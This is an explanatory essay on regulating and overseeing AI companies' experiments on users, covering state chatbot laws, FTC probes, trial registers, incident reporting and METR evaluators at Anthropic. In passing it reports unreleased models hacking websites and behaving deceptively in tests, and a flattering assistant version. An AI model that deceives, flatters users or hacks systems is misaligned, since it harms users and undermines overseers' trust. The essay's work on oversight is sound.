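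Some US states regulate companion chatbots. New York requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. It defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, a definition that could include a general assistant with memory.

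An earlier version of the California bill would also have required operators to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage heavy use. Legislators removed that provision, so the law requires a company to respond when a user is in crisis but leaves it free to train its chatbot to bring people back every day.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

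Consumer protection law is broader, because it covers unfair or deceptive practices in almost any product. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. The FTC came close to asking how the companies experiment on users.

The FTC opened a different probe in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The probe followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved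 deceptively in tests. The reported list does not include experiments on users, although documents about safeguards might describe some.

On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

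A subpoena can uncover records that a company would never volunteer, but it usually arrives after the harm. The prospect of one may also discourage companies from looking for harm. If a tester writes that a new version "felt off" and the company releases it anyway, the note could become evidence against it. Managers who expect this may prefer that nobody write such notes. A rule requiring companies to test for harm would reduce the incentive to avoid keeping records, because missing records would then count against them too.

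### Checking an experiment before and after it runs

An ethics board can reject a trial before anyone takes part. It can't approve every choice a contextual bandit makes, but it can approve limits on those choices, such as the permitted styles, the excluded topics and the cap on trials per person. A board of only employees would face the same commercial pressure as the engineers, so it needs some outside members.

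Review also takes time. OpenAI's flattering version was the default for about four days. If a board had needed two weeks to approve every change, including a return to the previous version, users would have had it for about eighteen days. A sensible rule would require approval for new trials but let a company stop a trial immediately.

A public register of experiments would make it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome result. Medical researchers already register many clinical trials this way. A company could record how many people an experiment will involve, what it is meant to increase, which guardrail metrics apply and when it will stop, and add the results afterwards. For a bandit, the entry would describe the permitted options, since the individual trials can't be listed in advance.

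Registering experiments could reveal product plans to competitors, and large platforms run so many tests that few people would read all the entries. Registration makes the most sense for trials that involve minors or sensitive subjects, or that change how an assistant relates to people. A few hundred entries about such trials would be more useful than thousands about minor design changes such as button colours.

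Giving researchers access to a company's data helps them check the company's own account. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study certain risks. Logs of past A/B tests would be more useful than viewing histories, because the platform assigned people to different versions at random. Researchers could compare the results for different age groups without exposing anyone to a new trial. This work takes months, so it is a poor way to stop a trial that is doing harm now.

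Giving user records to outside researchers puts private information at risk. Even without a name attached, a long viewing history may identify someone with an eating disorder, and conversations with an assistant are often more revealing. Researchers can do much of their work inside a secure system that lets them export only totals. This protects users better than handing over the records, but the company still controls the system.

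Incident reports are faster, and they become much more useful if each one records which version the user had. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are in a trial, chosen at random, and the company receives 12 reports of serious crises in a month. If the trial has no effect, the expected number of reports from people in it is

12 × 0.05 = 0.6.

The chance of four or more such reports is about 0.2%, so four would be a strong reason to stop the trial. This holds even if most crises go unreported, as long as people in the trial are no more likely than others to report one.

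If the same 12 reports leave out the version, readers can learn almost nothing about the trial from them. The reports also contain details of people's worst moments, so the company has to restrict who can read them. A company that searches carefully for crises will report more of them than one that doesn't look, so it may seem more dangerous.

In October 2026, a White House task force announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. The order followed a security incident involving government systems, so it may not cover a user who has a crisis during a chat.

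### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies from late 2026. Those at Anthropic come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators with access like an employee's can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto their findings.

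The first results suggest that the arrangement gives METR real but limited independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Unlike the company, METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

However, Anthropic can remove non-public information from METR's reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, which is more than they would know about an ordinary company report. They still can't check the reasoning themselves.

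Both reports are about AI speeding up AI research and don't cover how Anthropic tests versions of Claude on its users. A company could pass every check on catastrophic risk while running careless trials on lonely people. Reviewing those trials also takes different skills. Someone who is good at judging whether a model could escape human control may know little about eating disorders or clinical trial design.

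An evaluator could review a company's user experiments without reading everyone's chats. The company could first share the trial plans, the random assignments and the number of crises in each group. If the numbers differed, the evaluator could ask to read a small sample of the conversations behind them, with names removed. Strangers would still read what some users had told the assistant in confidence, so the company should tell people about this before they start using the assistant.
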